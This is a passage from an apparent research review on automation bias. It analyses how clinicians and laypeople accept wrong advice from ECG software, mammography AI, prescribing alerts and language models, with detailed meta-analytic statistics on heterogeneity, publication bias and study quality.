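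| The same: very experienced radiologists | 12 of 40 cases | Wrong rating | Correct advice | 17.7%* | 54.5%* | 36.8* | 3.1 |
| Goddard: 26 general practitioners, prescribing | 30% of cases | Switch from right to wrong | Own first answer | – | 5.2% of all cases | – | – |
| Rosbach and colleagues: 28 pathology experts | About half, with substantial errors | Switch from right to wrong | Own first estimate | – | 7% of all cases | – | – |
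| Engine checklist simulation: airline crews | – | Wrong checklist followed | Paper checklist | 25% | 75% | 50* | 3.0 |

The switching rates of 5.2% and 7% look much smaller than the other figures only because they are shares of all cases, including those with correct advice.

Three of the experiments also measured the benefit of correct advice, so the earlier crossover formula, harm divided by harm plus benefit, gives roughly how accurate each aid would have to be to break even. The result is 9/(9 + 15), or about 38%, for Tsai's ECG reports, 41% for dangerous drugs in Lyell's experiment, and about 80% for the AI in Jabbour's. The last figure is probably too high, because the standard model's advice was presumably not always correct. Even so, the three aids differ so much that the average crossover of 70% would have been a poor guide to any of them.

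### Computer-read electrocardiograms in practice

Participants in an experiment know that their mistakes won't harm any patient. Observing real clinics avoids this problem, and the richest source of such observations is the use of ECG-reading software, which hospitals have had for decades.

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes. They found that 442 of the labels were wrong, affecting 382 of the 1,085 patients. For 92 of these 382 patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the ECG did not correct the label.

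This is the source of the frequent claim that clinicians accept wrong ECG diagnoses in a quarter of cases. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, add that the errors led to unnecessary drugs in 10%, while Lindow and colleagues say that the misdiagnosis changed treatment in 42%. Both percentages are consistent with a count of about 39 patients, which is 10% of the 382 patients with a wrong label and 42% of the 92 whose physicians did not correct it.

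Lindow's team carried out a similar study in Swedish primary care, using every ECG recorded at 31 health centres over six months. The computer reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, in 988 patients and was wrong in 89 of them. It was wrong in 34% of its flutter diagnoses, compared with 7% of its fibrillation diagnoses. The researchers found the doctor's interpretation in 77 of the 89 patients' records, and in 36 of those (47%) the doctor had accepted the error. Twelve patients started unnecessary anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Their records showed no major bleeds.

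| Study | Setting | Computer diagnoses that were wrong | Wrong diagnoses that doctors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% of ECGs | 24% |
| Hwan Bae, as Lindow and colleagues report | Hospital | 9% | 15% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 47% |

The Swedish doctors accepted the software's errors about twice as often as the physicians in Bogun's study, but a smaller share of their patients ended up with a wrong diagnosis because the Swedish software was right more often. In Sweden, doctors accepted an error for 36 of the 988 patients with a computer diagnosis (3.6%), compared with 92 of 1,085 (8.5%) in Bogun's study.

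Lindow and colleagues suspect that general practitioners corrected fewer errors because they cannot be expected to have a specialist's skill with ECGs. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. This suggests a lack of expertise at least as much as excessive trust in the computer.

None of these acceptance rates measures automation bias, because nobody knows how the same doctors would have read the ECGs without the computer. About half of the misread ECGs in Sweden contained extra heartbeats, which make the rhythm irregular and can mislead people as well as computers. If the pooled risk ratio of 1.26 applied to Bogun's patients, physicians would have misdiagnosed 19% of them unaided, and the computer would account for only 5 of the 24 percentage points. The computer would account for all 24 if the physicians would never have diagnosed atrial fibrillation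 in these patients unaided.

Smith, a doctor who writes a blog about ECGs, draws a stronger conclusion from data of this kind. In his 2019 paper, physician-reviewed ECG readings were only 62% accurate when the software had been wrong, and he infers that the computer's interpretation made the physicians worse. He may be right, but the 62% figure isn't enough to show it, because residents in Tsai's trial who never saw the computer's report were right on only 57% of the ECGs that the computer had misread.

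The way researchers selected the ECGs hides other errors. Bogun's and Lindow's teams both started from ECGs that the computer had labelled as an abnormal rhythm, so they could not count cases of atrial fibrillation that both the computer and the doctor missed. Lindow's team also checked the medical records of only those patients whose label was wrong, so their data don't show how often doctors overruled a correct label, which is needed for a comparison with correct advice. A medical record also may not show whether a doctor studied the ECG and agreed with the computer or never looked at it.

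Field data have one strength the experiments lack, a realistic rate of errors. In three of the experiments above, about half of the advice was wrong or came from a biased model, which may have made participants suspicious. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on highly accurate automation, and so are less likely to notice when it fails. If that holds in clinics, the experiments may underestimate how often doctors accept a rare error.

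### Differences between domains with the same baseline

Much of the contrast between mammography and other tasks may disappear with a common baseline. In Lyell's experiment, harm from wrong advice made up 41% of the gap in omission errors between correct and wrong alerts, and the loss of correct advice made up the rest. In Jabbour's experiment, harm made up 80% of the gap. If the share in Dratsch's experiment was between these values, wrong suggestions lowered inexperienced readers' accuracy by 25 to 48 percentage points compared with no suggestion, a risk ratio of 1.4 to 2.5 instead of 4.0. For very experienced readers, the drop was 15 to 29 points, a risk ratio of 1.4 to 2.2. This is guesswork, but both ranges include Taib's ratio of 2.1.

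The size of the effect seems to depend more on the type of error the aid makes than on the branch of medicine. When the aid offered a wrong diagnosis, errors rose by 9 points in Tsai's trial and 11 in Jabbour's, close to the 12 points in Goddard's pooled studies. When the aid failed to warn of a danger, they rose by 29 points among medical students who were prescribing drugs and by 32 among experienced mammogram readers. These two groups had little in common except that the aid gave them nothing to check, whereas a doctor can test a wrong diagnosis against the patient's symptoms. Two experiments are not enough to establish that the type of error matters more, especially when one had only ten readers.

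The effect of false alerts varies most, from a 57-point increase in errors to an 18-point decrease. Taib's readers could judge a marked area with skills they used every day, and the AI showed them how suspicious the area was. Lyell's students had to look up an unfamiliar drug and justify themselves if they disagreed with the alert. These circumstances seem more likely to explain the range than any general difference between radiology and prescribing.

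The benefit of experience is also less certain than it seems. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists may have made fewer errors after wrong suggestions only because they were more accurate without advice, a difference that the correct suggestions would have hidden. Long experience did not protect Taib's readers when the AI missed cancers.

It remains unknown whether doctors are easier to mislead than pilots or public officials, because the experiments on teachers' contracts and the engine simulation used other comparisons. The closest comparable figure is the 5.3-point loss from wrong advice in *Beyond AI advice*. That loss is smaller than any of the clinical losses above, but it is an average over medical and non-medical tasks, so it cannot be used to compare medicine with other fields.

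## Heterogeneity, publication bias and study quality

The four clinical studies behind the pooled risk ratio of 1.26 gave ratios between 1.2 and 1.6. The experiments by Jabbour, Lyell, Taib and their colleagues, which also had an unaided baseline, gave ratios between 0.8 and 8.7. The pooled ratio may still be about right for the kind of task Goddard pooled, but it is a poor predictor of the effect of a different aid in a different hospital, and including unpublished studies might have changed it.

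### A prediction interval for the clinical estimate

A prediction interval requires the pooled mean, its standard error and tau, the standard deviation of the true effects. On the logarithmic scale, the mean is ln(1.26), or 0.231. The 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.44 implies a standard error of

(ln 1.44 − ln 1.11) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.066

The difficulty is tau. Goddard reports an estimate of zero, but four studies cannot establish that. The calculation here assumes a tau of 0.10 purely for illustration. If the average were exactly 1.26, about 95% of settings would then have true risk ratios between 1.04 and 1.53, a modest spread for tasks as different as reading an ECG and checking a drug infusion. The prediction interval follows from

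√(0.10² + 0.066²) ≈ 0.12

exp(0.231 ± 4.303 × 0.12) ≈ 0.75 to 2.1

The multiplier of 4.303 comes from a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of studies. Some statisticians subtract only one, as in the earlier example with ten studies. Here, that would give a multiplier of 3.182 and a narrower interval.

| Assumed tau | Range of 95% of true risk ratios | Prediction interval (multiplier 4.303) | Prediction interval (multiplier 3.182) |
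|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 only | 0.95 to 1.7 | 1.02 to 1.6 |
| 0.10 | 1.04 to 1.53 | 0.75 to 2.1 | 0.86 to 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 to 1.86 | 0.51 to 3.1 | 0.64 to 2.5 |

If 20% of clinicians get a task wrong unaided, a ratio of 0.75 would mean that wrong advice lowers the error rate to 15%, and a ratio of 2.1 would mean that it raises the rate to 42%. The lower end mostly reflects the uncertainty of having only four studies and isn't evidence that wrong advice helps anyone.

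The table slightly understates the uncertainty because it keeps the mean and its standard error fixed. Reweighting the four studies for a tau of 0.10 moves the average to about 1.28 and widens the interval from 0.75–2.1 to about 0.72–2.3.

By a rough calculation from the four studies' weights, the usual test for heterogeneity would reach significance only about one time in six if tau were 0.10 and a little under half the time if it were 0.20.

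The confidence interval also depends on the method. *Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots*, a review of chatbots that assess surgical patients, uses the Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman method, which allows for the small number of studies by using the t-distribution and the observed scatter of the results. For Goddard's four studies, this method gives an interval of 1.08 to 1.46. The four results are closer together than chance would usually produce, which makes this interval artificially narrow. A common safeguard corrects for this and widens the interval to 1.02 to 1.56. The average effect still appears to be harmful, but the interval only narrowly excludes 1, the value for no effect.

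### Looking for missing studies

Suppose ten teams test whether doctors follow wrong advice, and journals accept only the five papers that report large effects. A meta-analysis of those five will overstate the effect, however carefully the analysts do it. Statisticians have several indirect ways to check for missing studies.

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, so that the most precise studies are at the top. Small studies scatter widely by chance, so the points should form an inverted funnel. If small studies with unimpressive results went unpublished, one of the funnel's bottom corners will be empty.

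Egger's test puts a number on the asymmetry. In one common form, it fits the line

effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

A slope b₁ near zero means small and large studies report similar effects on average, and a positive slope means less precise studies report larger effects. The test detects this pattern but not its cause. The true effect may be larger in small studies, for example because they use harder cases or less experienced participants.

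Trim-and-fill is meant to correct the asymmetry. It removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side of the funnel, re-estimates the centre, then restores those studies and adds hypothetical mirror images of them on the other side. The number added is an estimate of how many studies are missing.

Selection models instead assume that a study's chance of publication depends on its p-value. Suppose a meta-analysis has 40 significant studies in which wrong advice raises the error rate by 12 percentage points on average, and 20 non-significant ones in which it raises it by 2. If the studies are equally large, the average is 8.7 points. If non-significant studies were half as likely to be published as significant ones, each of those 20 counts twice, and the corrected average is 7 points. In a real analysis, the model has to estimate that relative likelihood from the data.

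Funnel plots, trim-and-fill and selection models don't work with only four studies. Goddard wrote that she had too few for a funnel plot, though she printed one "for information". A gap in a plot of four points isn't evidence of missing studies, so trim-and-fill has no basis for imputing any. A selection model would have to estimate how journals treat significant and non-significant results from two of each.

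Running Egger's regression on the four studies anyway gives a positive slope, with a p-value of about 0.15, because Sowan's and Southern's studies are the least precise and have the largest risk ratios. The line predicts a risk ratio of about 1.0, or no automation bias, for a perfectly precise study, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.6. Most of the slope comes from Southern's study, which counted treatment decisions as well as ECG readings. That difference, rather than missing studies, could explain its larger effect.

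A common rule is to test for publication bias only when there are at least ten studies. *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education*, a review of AI-assisted training, followed this rule and drew no funnel plot. But *Efficacy of Automatic 3D Segmentation of the Upper Airway*, a review of software that outlines airways on scans, applied Egger's test to four studies with an I-squared of 98% and reported no significant bias. With so few and such varied studies, the test would probably have missed even severe bias.

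### Which meta-analyses passed the tests

The larger syntheses of human–AI performance have enough data for these tests. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, extended their 2024 work to generative AI with a pipeline of AI agents that find papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the pipeline had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As in the 2024 work, the average effect is positive for augmentation and negative for synergy.

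| Synthesis and outcome | Effect sizes | Egger's test | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard: erroneous advice against unaided baseline | 4 | None | Funnel plot for information only |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024: synergy | 370 | p = 0.44 | Rank correlation, p = 0.12 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024: augmentation | 370 | p = 0.002 | Rank correlation, p < 0.0001 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026: synergy | 171 | p = 0.098 | Trim-and-fill adds no studies |
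| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026: augmentation | 1,955 | p < 0.001 | Trim-and-fill adds no studies |

The rank correlation test checks whether effect sizes rise with their sampling variance. In the 2024 meta-analysis, both this test and Egger's test showed asymmetry in the comparison with people alone, where Egger's slope was 1.95. If that slope is per unit of standard error, as in the equation above, a study with a standard error of 0.3 would on average have a g about 0.4 higher than one with a standard error of 0.1. The pooled benefit of 0.64 is therefore probably too high.

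The tests showed no significant asymmetry for synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues add that journals would presumably favour experiments in which people and AI gain from working together, so publication bias is unlikely to have produced a negative average. This argument is good but not decisive, because a finding that doctors worsen the results of an accurate AI is also newsworthy.

In the 2026 results for augmentation, Egger's test showed strong asymmetry, but trim-and-fill estimated no missing studies. The results can differ because the two methods detect different patterns, and neither method is reliable when true effects vary greatly. I-squared was about 93% for augmentation and 94% for synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that trim-and-fill does not settle whether there is publication bias. They also excluded preprints and theses, which might contain unpublished null results.

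Berger and colleagues came closest to a selection-model check when they reanalyzed the 2024 data for their argument about feedback. They used robust Bayesian model averaging, which can combine models that assume publication bias with models that do not. Synergy in conditions without feedback remained slightly negative.

None of these tests concerns wrong advice, so the published studies could pass every test in the table and still exaggerate automation bias. Publication bias might instead lead older clinical work to understate it, because teams that had built a helpful system had little reason to emphasize negative consultations.

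### Design features that move the estimate

Some of the heterogeneity comes from experimenters' choices, such as how often the aid is wrong. Researchers usually set a high error rate so that they have enough errors to analyse. Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong in 30% of trials after an initial error-free run, and the AI in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how to present AI advice, was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants in that experiment accepted wrong advice in 15.3% of all trials, or 61% of the trials with wrong advice. Making the aid wrong more often raises the first percentage but probably lowers the second.

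Goddard cites several studies in which highly but not perfectly reliable systems led to more complacency, and one in which people performed better with a less reliable system. Laboratory studies with error-prone aids may therefore underestimate how often people accept the rare error of a very reliable one, though the evidence comes mainly from monitoring tasks.

Obvious errors, like the false marks in Moberg's study, reduce the measured effect, and subtle ones increase it. A researcher who picks only convincing errors will therefore find more automation bias than one who uses the errors a real system makes. The result also depends on whether a study measures commission or omission errors. Skitka's team found more commission than omission errors in two flight simulations, while Mosier and colleagues (1997) found omission errors in 55% of cases and no commission errors. Lyell and colleagues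 describe experiments in which participants followed the automation even after looking at information that was sufficient to show it was wrong.

Including students generally raises the estimated effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points for both. Because the study compared answers before and after the feedback, some of the changes may reflect participants reconsidering on their own rather than the AI's influence.

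The evidence on crowdworkers is less direct. In the 2026 meta-analysis, they benefited less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001), but participant type made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. A smaller benefit might mean that crowdworkers accepted more wrong advice, ignored more correct advice or paid less attention, and the pooled data can't separate these explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues also did not correct for the number of moderators they tested.

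The evidence that higher stakes reduce automation bias is mixed. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. It also cites an experiment in which crews of two or more did no better than individuals, but participants did better when they were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify. Paying for accuracy seems to help less. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that this effect persisted when participants had an incentive to be accurate. Higher stakes did not significantly change the effect of AI advice in two of its regressions (p = 0.31 and p = 0.58), but weakened it in another (p = 0.006). Experiments without real consequences may therefore overstate the bias somewhat, but the size of that error is unknown. Vaccaro and colleagues treat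 differences in incentives as a further source of noise in their data.

Taking several effects from one sample mainly makes a result look more precise than it is. Suppose each of Tsai's 30 physicians contributed 6 of the 180 readings in each condition, and that readings by the same physician have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, is

1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5

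The 180 readings then carry about as much information as 120 independent ones. If the same physicians read ECGs in both conditions, comparing each physician's readings between conditions would offset some of this loss.

Vaccaro's 370 effect sizes came from only 106 experiments. The researchers used a three-level model, which separates variation within experiments from variation between them, and standard errors that allow for shared participants. When they grouped effects by paper instead of by experiment, average synergy changed only from −0.23 to −0.25, so dependence between effects does not explain their result. Goddard's analysis did not adjust for dependence among Tsai's repeated readings or between Southern's two outcomes per resident.

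Studies also differ in whether they record people's answers before showing them the advice. Four datasets in *Beyond AI advice* lacked these first answers, so Berger and colleagues compared the advised group with an unaided group on each case and counted a shift towards the AI's answer as acceptance. If the advised group had moved away from the AI's answer, they set acceptance for that case to zero. This rule can produce a positive acceptance rate by chance alone. If advice had no effect, and chance moved half the cases 10 points towards the AI and half 10 points away, the calculated average would be 5% instead of zero. Berger and colleagues also recorded zero when the unaided group already agreed unanimously with the AI, or when the calculated rate exceeded 100%. These zeros lower the estimate, so the direction of the net bias is unclear.

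### Weak studies of clinical AI

Many of the underlying studies were poor. Vasey and colleagues (2021) reviewed 37 studies, published between 2010 and May 2019, that compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without machine learning software. All 37 systems analysed medical images. The reviewers considered the tasks and measures too varied to pool the results, so they counted them instead. Of 107 results with a significance test, 54 showed an increase in the measure, 4 a decrease, and 49 no clear change.

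They rated 28 of the studies (76%) at high risk of bias in at least one of the four areas of QUADAS-2, a checklist for research on diagnostic accuracy. Bias here means a flaw in the study that could distort its result, not automation bias. No study was at low risk in all four. They rated fewer studies, 6 (16%), at serious or critical risk on a separate checklist for comparisons between groups.

Some of these flaws would directly affect an estimate of automation bias. Many studies selected their cases instead of taking consecutive or random patients, and in the median study 44% of test cases had the target disease. Readers who know that disease is common in the test may accept a false alarm more readily than they would in a screening clinic, where nearly everyone is healthy. Researchers also often withheld clinical information that a doctor would normally have, which left readers with one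 less way to catch the AI's mistakes. Three studies used the software's training cases as test cases, which would make the AI look unusually accurate and give readers few errors to accept.

The median study had four clinicians, who read a median of 123 cases each. With so many readings, a study can produce a small p-value that applies only to the clinicians in it. Vasey and colleagues point out that resampling the cases, as some researchers did, shows whether the same clinicians would improve on new patients, but not whether other clinicians would.

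Only 13 studies included training on the software beforehand, and only 4 reported what users thought of it. In the six studies with representative clinical conditions, 16 of 20 results with a significance test showed no difference in performance. Laboratory estimates of benefit, and possibly of harm, may not carry over to the clinic.

Automating the review process introduces other risks. One is that an AI model checking another's work could easily misread the same table in the same way. In AutoAnalysis, a second AI agent checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of decisions at the first screening and 83% after full-text review, and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked samples of 30 themselves, but they regard these as sanity checks and call for larger independent audits.

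### Large trials with little explanation

Differences between studies can be hard to explain even with plenty of data. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, analysed 122 controlled trials with over 1.2 million patients and 10,790 health care providers, but could not explain why some systems worked much better than others.

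These trials tested prompts in patients' electronic records, such as a reminder to vaccinate or a warning about a drug, and measured the share of patients who received the recommended care. On average, decision support raised that share by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the median control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care, so a typical system would raise this to about 45%. Across the 30 trials that reported yes/no clinical outcomes, such as reaching a blood pressure target, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points.

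I-squared was 76%, and the best quarter of the trials reported improvements between 10 and 62 points. If the improvements followed a normal distribution, these figures would imply a standard deviation of roughly 5 points for the true effects, and the effect of a new system might range from slight harm to an improvement of about 16 points. The real distribution has a longer upper tail, since one trial reported an improvement of 62 points.

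Kwan and colleagues tested many possible explanations for the heterogeneity. Improvements were 14.7 points larger in paediatric settings and 3.7 points larger in trials with fewer patients than the median. The small-trial difference could reflect publication bias or closer attention to each site. Their final model kept paediatric settings and low initial adherence to recommendations, but heterogeneity remained essentially unchanged, so a hospital could predict little about its own improvement from these two factors.

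The choice of outcome can also change the average improvement, which rose from 5.8 to 8.5 points when Kwan and colleagues took only the largest improvement from each trial. A review of automation bias that took the most striking error rate from each experiment would exaggerate the effect in the same way. Of the 113 trials that assigned whole groups of patients or providers, 18 were analysed as if every patient were independent. Kwan and colleagues could correct for this because they had the original counts and could estimate how similar patients within a group were.

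Kwan's average measures the benefit of following recommendations, not the harm of following wrong ones. In Kwan's moderator analysis, systems that made clinicians give a reason for rejecting a recommendation improved adherence by 4.8 points more than systems that did not (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 9.6). The prescribing software in Lyell's experiment also required a reason, and its users followed most of the false alerts. Requiring a reason to increase adherence may therefore also make clinicians less likely to override the system when it is wrong, and a trial that counts only recommended care would not detect this harm.

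## Evidence from language models and how far older findings carry over

Most aids in the older studies did one job, such as labelling an ECG or flagging a drug, whereas a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, answers almost any question in fluent prose. No meta-analysis appears to have pooled how people respond to a language model's mistakes. The evidence consists of a few experiments from 2025 and 2026, and several of them lack the comparison needed to measure how much harm the mistakes did.

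### A pooled estimate from two studies

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 for studies that compared clinicians working with and without a language model. Ten peer-reviewed studies met their criteria, but only two contributed to the accuracy estimate. The pooled risk ratio for correct answers was 1.59 in favour of using the model, whereas the older clinical estimate of 1.26 is a risk ratio for wrong answers, where a value above 1 means more errors.

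The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74. Taken literally, a language model might cut clinicians' chance of being right by 92% or multiply it by 33. The upper limit is impossible unless clinicians are right less than about 3% of the time on their own. Half the width of the interval, on the logarithmic scale, is

(ln 32.74 − ln 0.08) / 2 ≈ 3.01

An analyst gets this half-width by multiplying the standard error by a number from a reference distribution. For two studies, a t-distribution with one degree of freedom gives a multiplier of 12.7, which implies a standard error of 0.24. With the multiplier from a normal distribution, the same standard error gives

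exp(0.464 ± 1.96 × 0.237) ≈ 1.0 to 2.5

which a hurried reader might take for a fairly secure benefit. The reported width therefore fits the Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman method, which uses the t-distribution. A normal multiplier could produce the same width only with a standard error of about 1.5, and that would require two tiny or flatly contradictory studies.

The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but it leaves the size of the benefit almost unknown. The result for a second outcome is probably less certain than it looks. In two studies that scored diagnosis and management together, clinicians with a language model did 4.9 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). If this interval used the same multiplier of 12.7, the standard error was only 0.33 points, so the two studies' results must have been within about a point of each other, assuming similar weights.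 Two studies can easily agree that closely by chance. The prediction interval, from −32 to 41 points, is a better guide to what a third study might find.

Like the estimates of human–AI synergy, these averages mix cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so even precise averages would not measure automation bias. A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, illustrates the problem. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians in that trial had a median score of 76% with a language model and 74% with conventional resources alone. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The physicians evidently didn't use most of the model's good advice, but the scores don't show how much of its bad advice they followed.

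### Planted errors and trained physicians

Qazi and colleagues designed a trial specifically to measure automation bias with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, for a total of 264 cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

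The control group saw the model's recommendations unaltered. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations shown to the other group. According to the registry entry on MedPath, the errors were to be subtle and clinically significant, but trained doctors should be able to identify them. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), is dated about three weeks before the trial began, so the researchers had an analysis plan before they collected data.

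Reviewers scored the reasoning without knowing each physician's group. Scores averaged 84.9% in the control group and 73.3% in the group with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

If the leading diagnosis is scored as simply right or wrong, these last scores imply error rates of 9.5% and 23.9%, or a risk ratio of about 2.5. This ratio is not directly comparable with the older, much lower 1.26, because the control group here had good advice and the older control groups had none.

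There is also a distortion in the opposite direction. The averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups saw unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap arose on the other three, and the score there was

2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7%

which is 23 points below the control group, not 12.

The trial did not measure how these physicians would have scored with no advice, so we can't tell how much of the 23-point gap is harm. Suppose they would have scored 74%, like the physicians with conventional resources in Goh's trial, whose reviewers assessed similar aspects of reasoning. Planted errors would then have lowered their scores by about 12 points, and good advice would have raised them by 11. That loss would be about as large as the 12-point rise in errors in Goddard's four pooled clinical studies, but this is only an illustration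 because the doctors and cases in the two trials differed.

Physicians in the trial still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training reduced the bias, because all of them had taken it.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Most experiments on advice force people to choose an answer, but in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro let participants decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They chose details rarely mentioned online so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would tend to make up an answer.

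In the first experiment, participants could send the question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later experiments used three stored answers per question from the first. Some participants in experiments 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

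| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored advice on request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: on request, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
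| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: automatic advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with AI almost stopped declining to answer, and they got fewer answers right. In experiment 2, average confidence when no money was at stake rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Two of the 18 stored answers, the green turtle and a white football kit, are correct according to the researchers' answer key. Someone who copied every answer would be right about 11% of the time. Participants with AI and no money at stake were right 7% to 11% of the time, so most of them were probably doing little more than copying.

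Unlike Qazi's trial, these experiments have an unaided baseline, which allows a risk ratio, but the ratio depends on what counts as an error. In experiment 4, in the condition without money, wrong answers rose from 38% to 92%, a ratio of 2.4. If declining to answer also counts as a failure, failures rose from 73% to 93%, a ratio of 1.3. The closeness of the second ratio to the clinical 1.26 is a coincidence, because with 73% failing unaided it could not have exceeded 1.4.

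The option to answer "I don't know" matters in practice because a doctor who admits to not knowing can order a test or ask a colleague, as some of the doctors in Lindow's Swedish study did. Of the 53 extra wrong answers per 100 in experiment 4, about 33 replaced an "I don't know" and 20 replaced a correct answer. An experiment that forces participants to pick an answer would miss the shift from "I don't know" to a wrong answer, or count part of it as lucky guesses that the AI turned into wrong answers.

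The participants may have been delegating sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they cannot have been, since the advice was usually wrong. The participants did not know that, and they may have had good experiences with better models. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. If someone has no idea what colour the turtle is, it is reasonable to copy a system that is usually right about such things. The jump in confidence is harder to defend, though it could be reasonable for the same reason.

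### Wrong advice without a loss

An experiment with GPT-5-mini gave a much milder result. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources on specialist knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. They selected 191 questions on which the model had low confidence and showed online workers, who were not experts, its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

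On the 122 of these questions that the researchers kept for testing, accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right (p = 0.006) and 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.213).

Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as overreliance, because the help did little good where people most needed it. But harm from wrong advice would have lowered accuracy, and accuracy did not fall. A rough interval calculated from the p-value runs from −3 to 14 points, which includes a small loss but not one as large as those in the clinical experiments.

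The design may explain much of this. People who answer only 28% of questions correctly have few right answers that a wrong suggestion could lead them to change. With two suggestions, the second may also be right when the first is wrong, although participants tended to fix on the first even then. Showing two competing answers also makes the uncertainty obvious, which a single confidently worded paragraph does not.

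### Fluent prose

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) collect the reasons to expect more overreliance on language models than on earlier systems. One is that a model's invented facts are worded as confidently as its true ones, so readers may mistake polished writing for reliability. An ECG program's wrong labels are also worded like its right ones, but they come without the supporting argument that a language model can provide.

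This predicts a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. An experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 comes closer to a direct test. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department.

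Among laypeople, explanations from a language model produced the largest improvement in accuracy when the AI was right, about 13%, and the largest decline when it was wrong, about 21%. If these figures share a baseline, the AI would have to be right about 62% of the time (21/34) for the gains to offset the losses. Most working systems would be right more often than that, so the same explanations could make laypeople more accurate overall but also more likely to err when the AI is wrong.

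In a study led by Orson Xu, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing rationale. Medical students followed the wrong advice more readily than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence.

That seems hard to reconcile with Qazi's trial, in which physicians' performance fell considerably. Part of the difference is the baseline, since some of that fall came from not having help. The tasks may also matter, because a physician can compare a claim about a skin lesion with the picture but may have no picture to check when a long diagnostic argument contains a subtle error.

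The skin experiment does not show whether the prose itself caused the effect, because an explanation adds reasons as well as fluency, and people may have responded to the reasons. A cleaner test would keep the same wrong reasons and vary only how fluently they are written.

### Choosing whether to ask

Many older aids show their output automatically, whereas people usually choose whether to ask a chatbot. This should reduce the average effect, because people can't follow advice they haven't seen. But people presumably ask when they are unsure, and so less able to notice a mistake.

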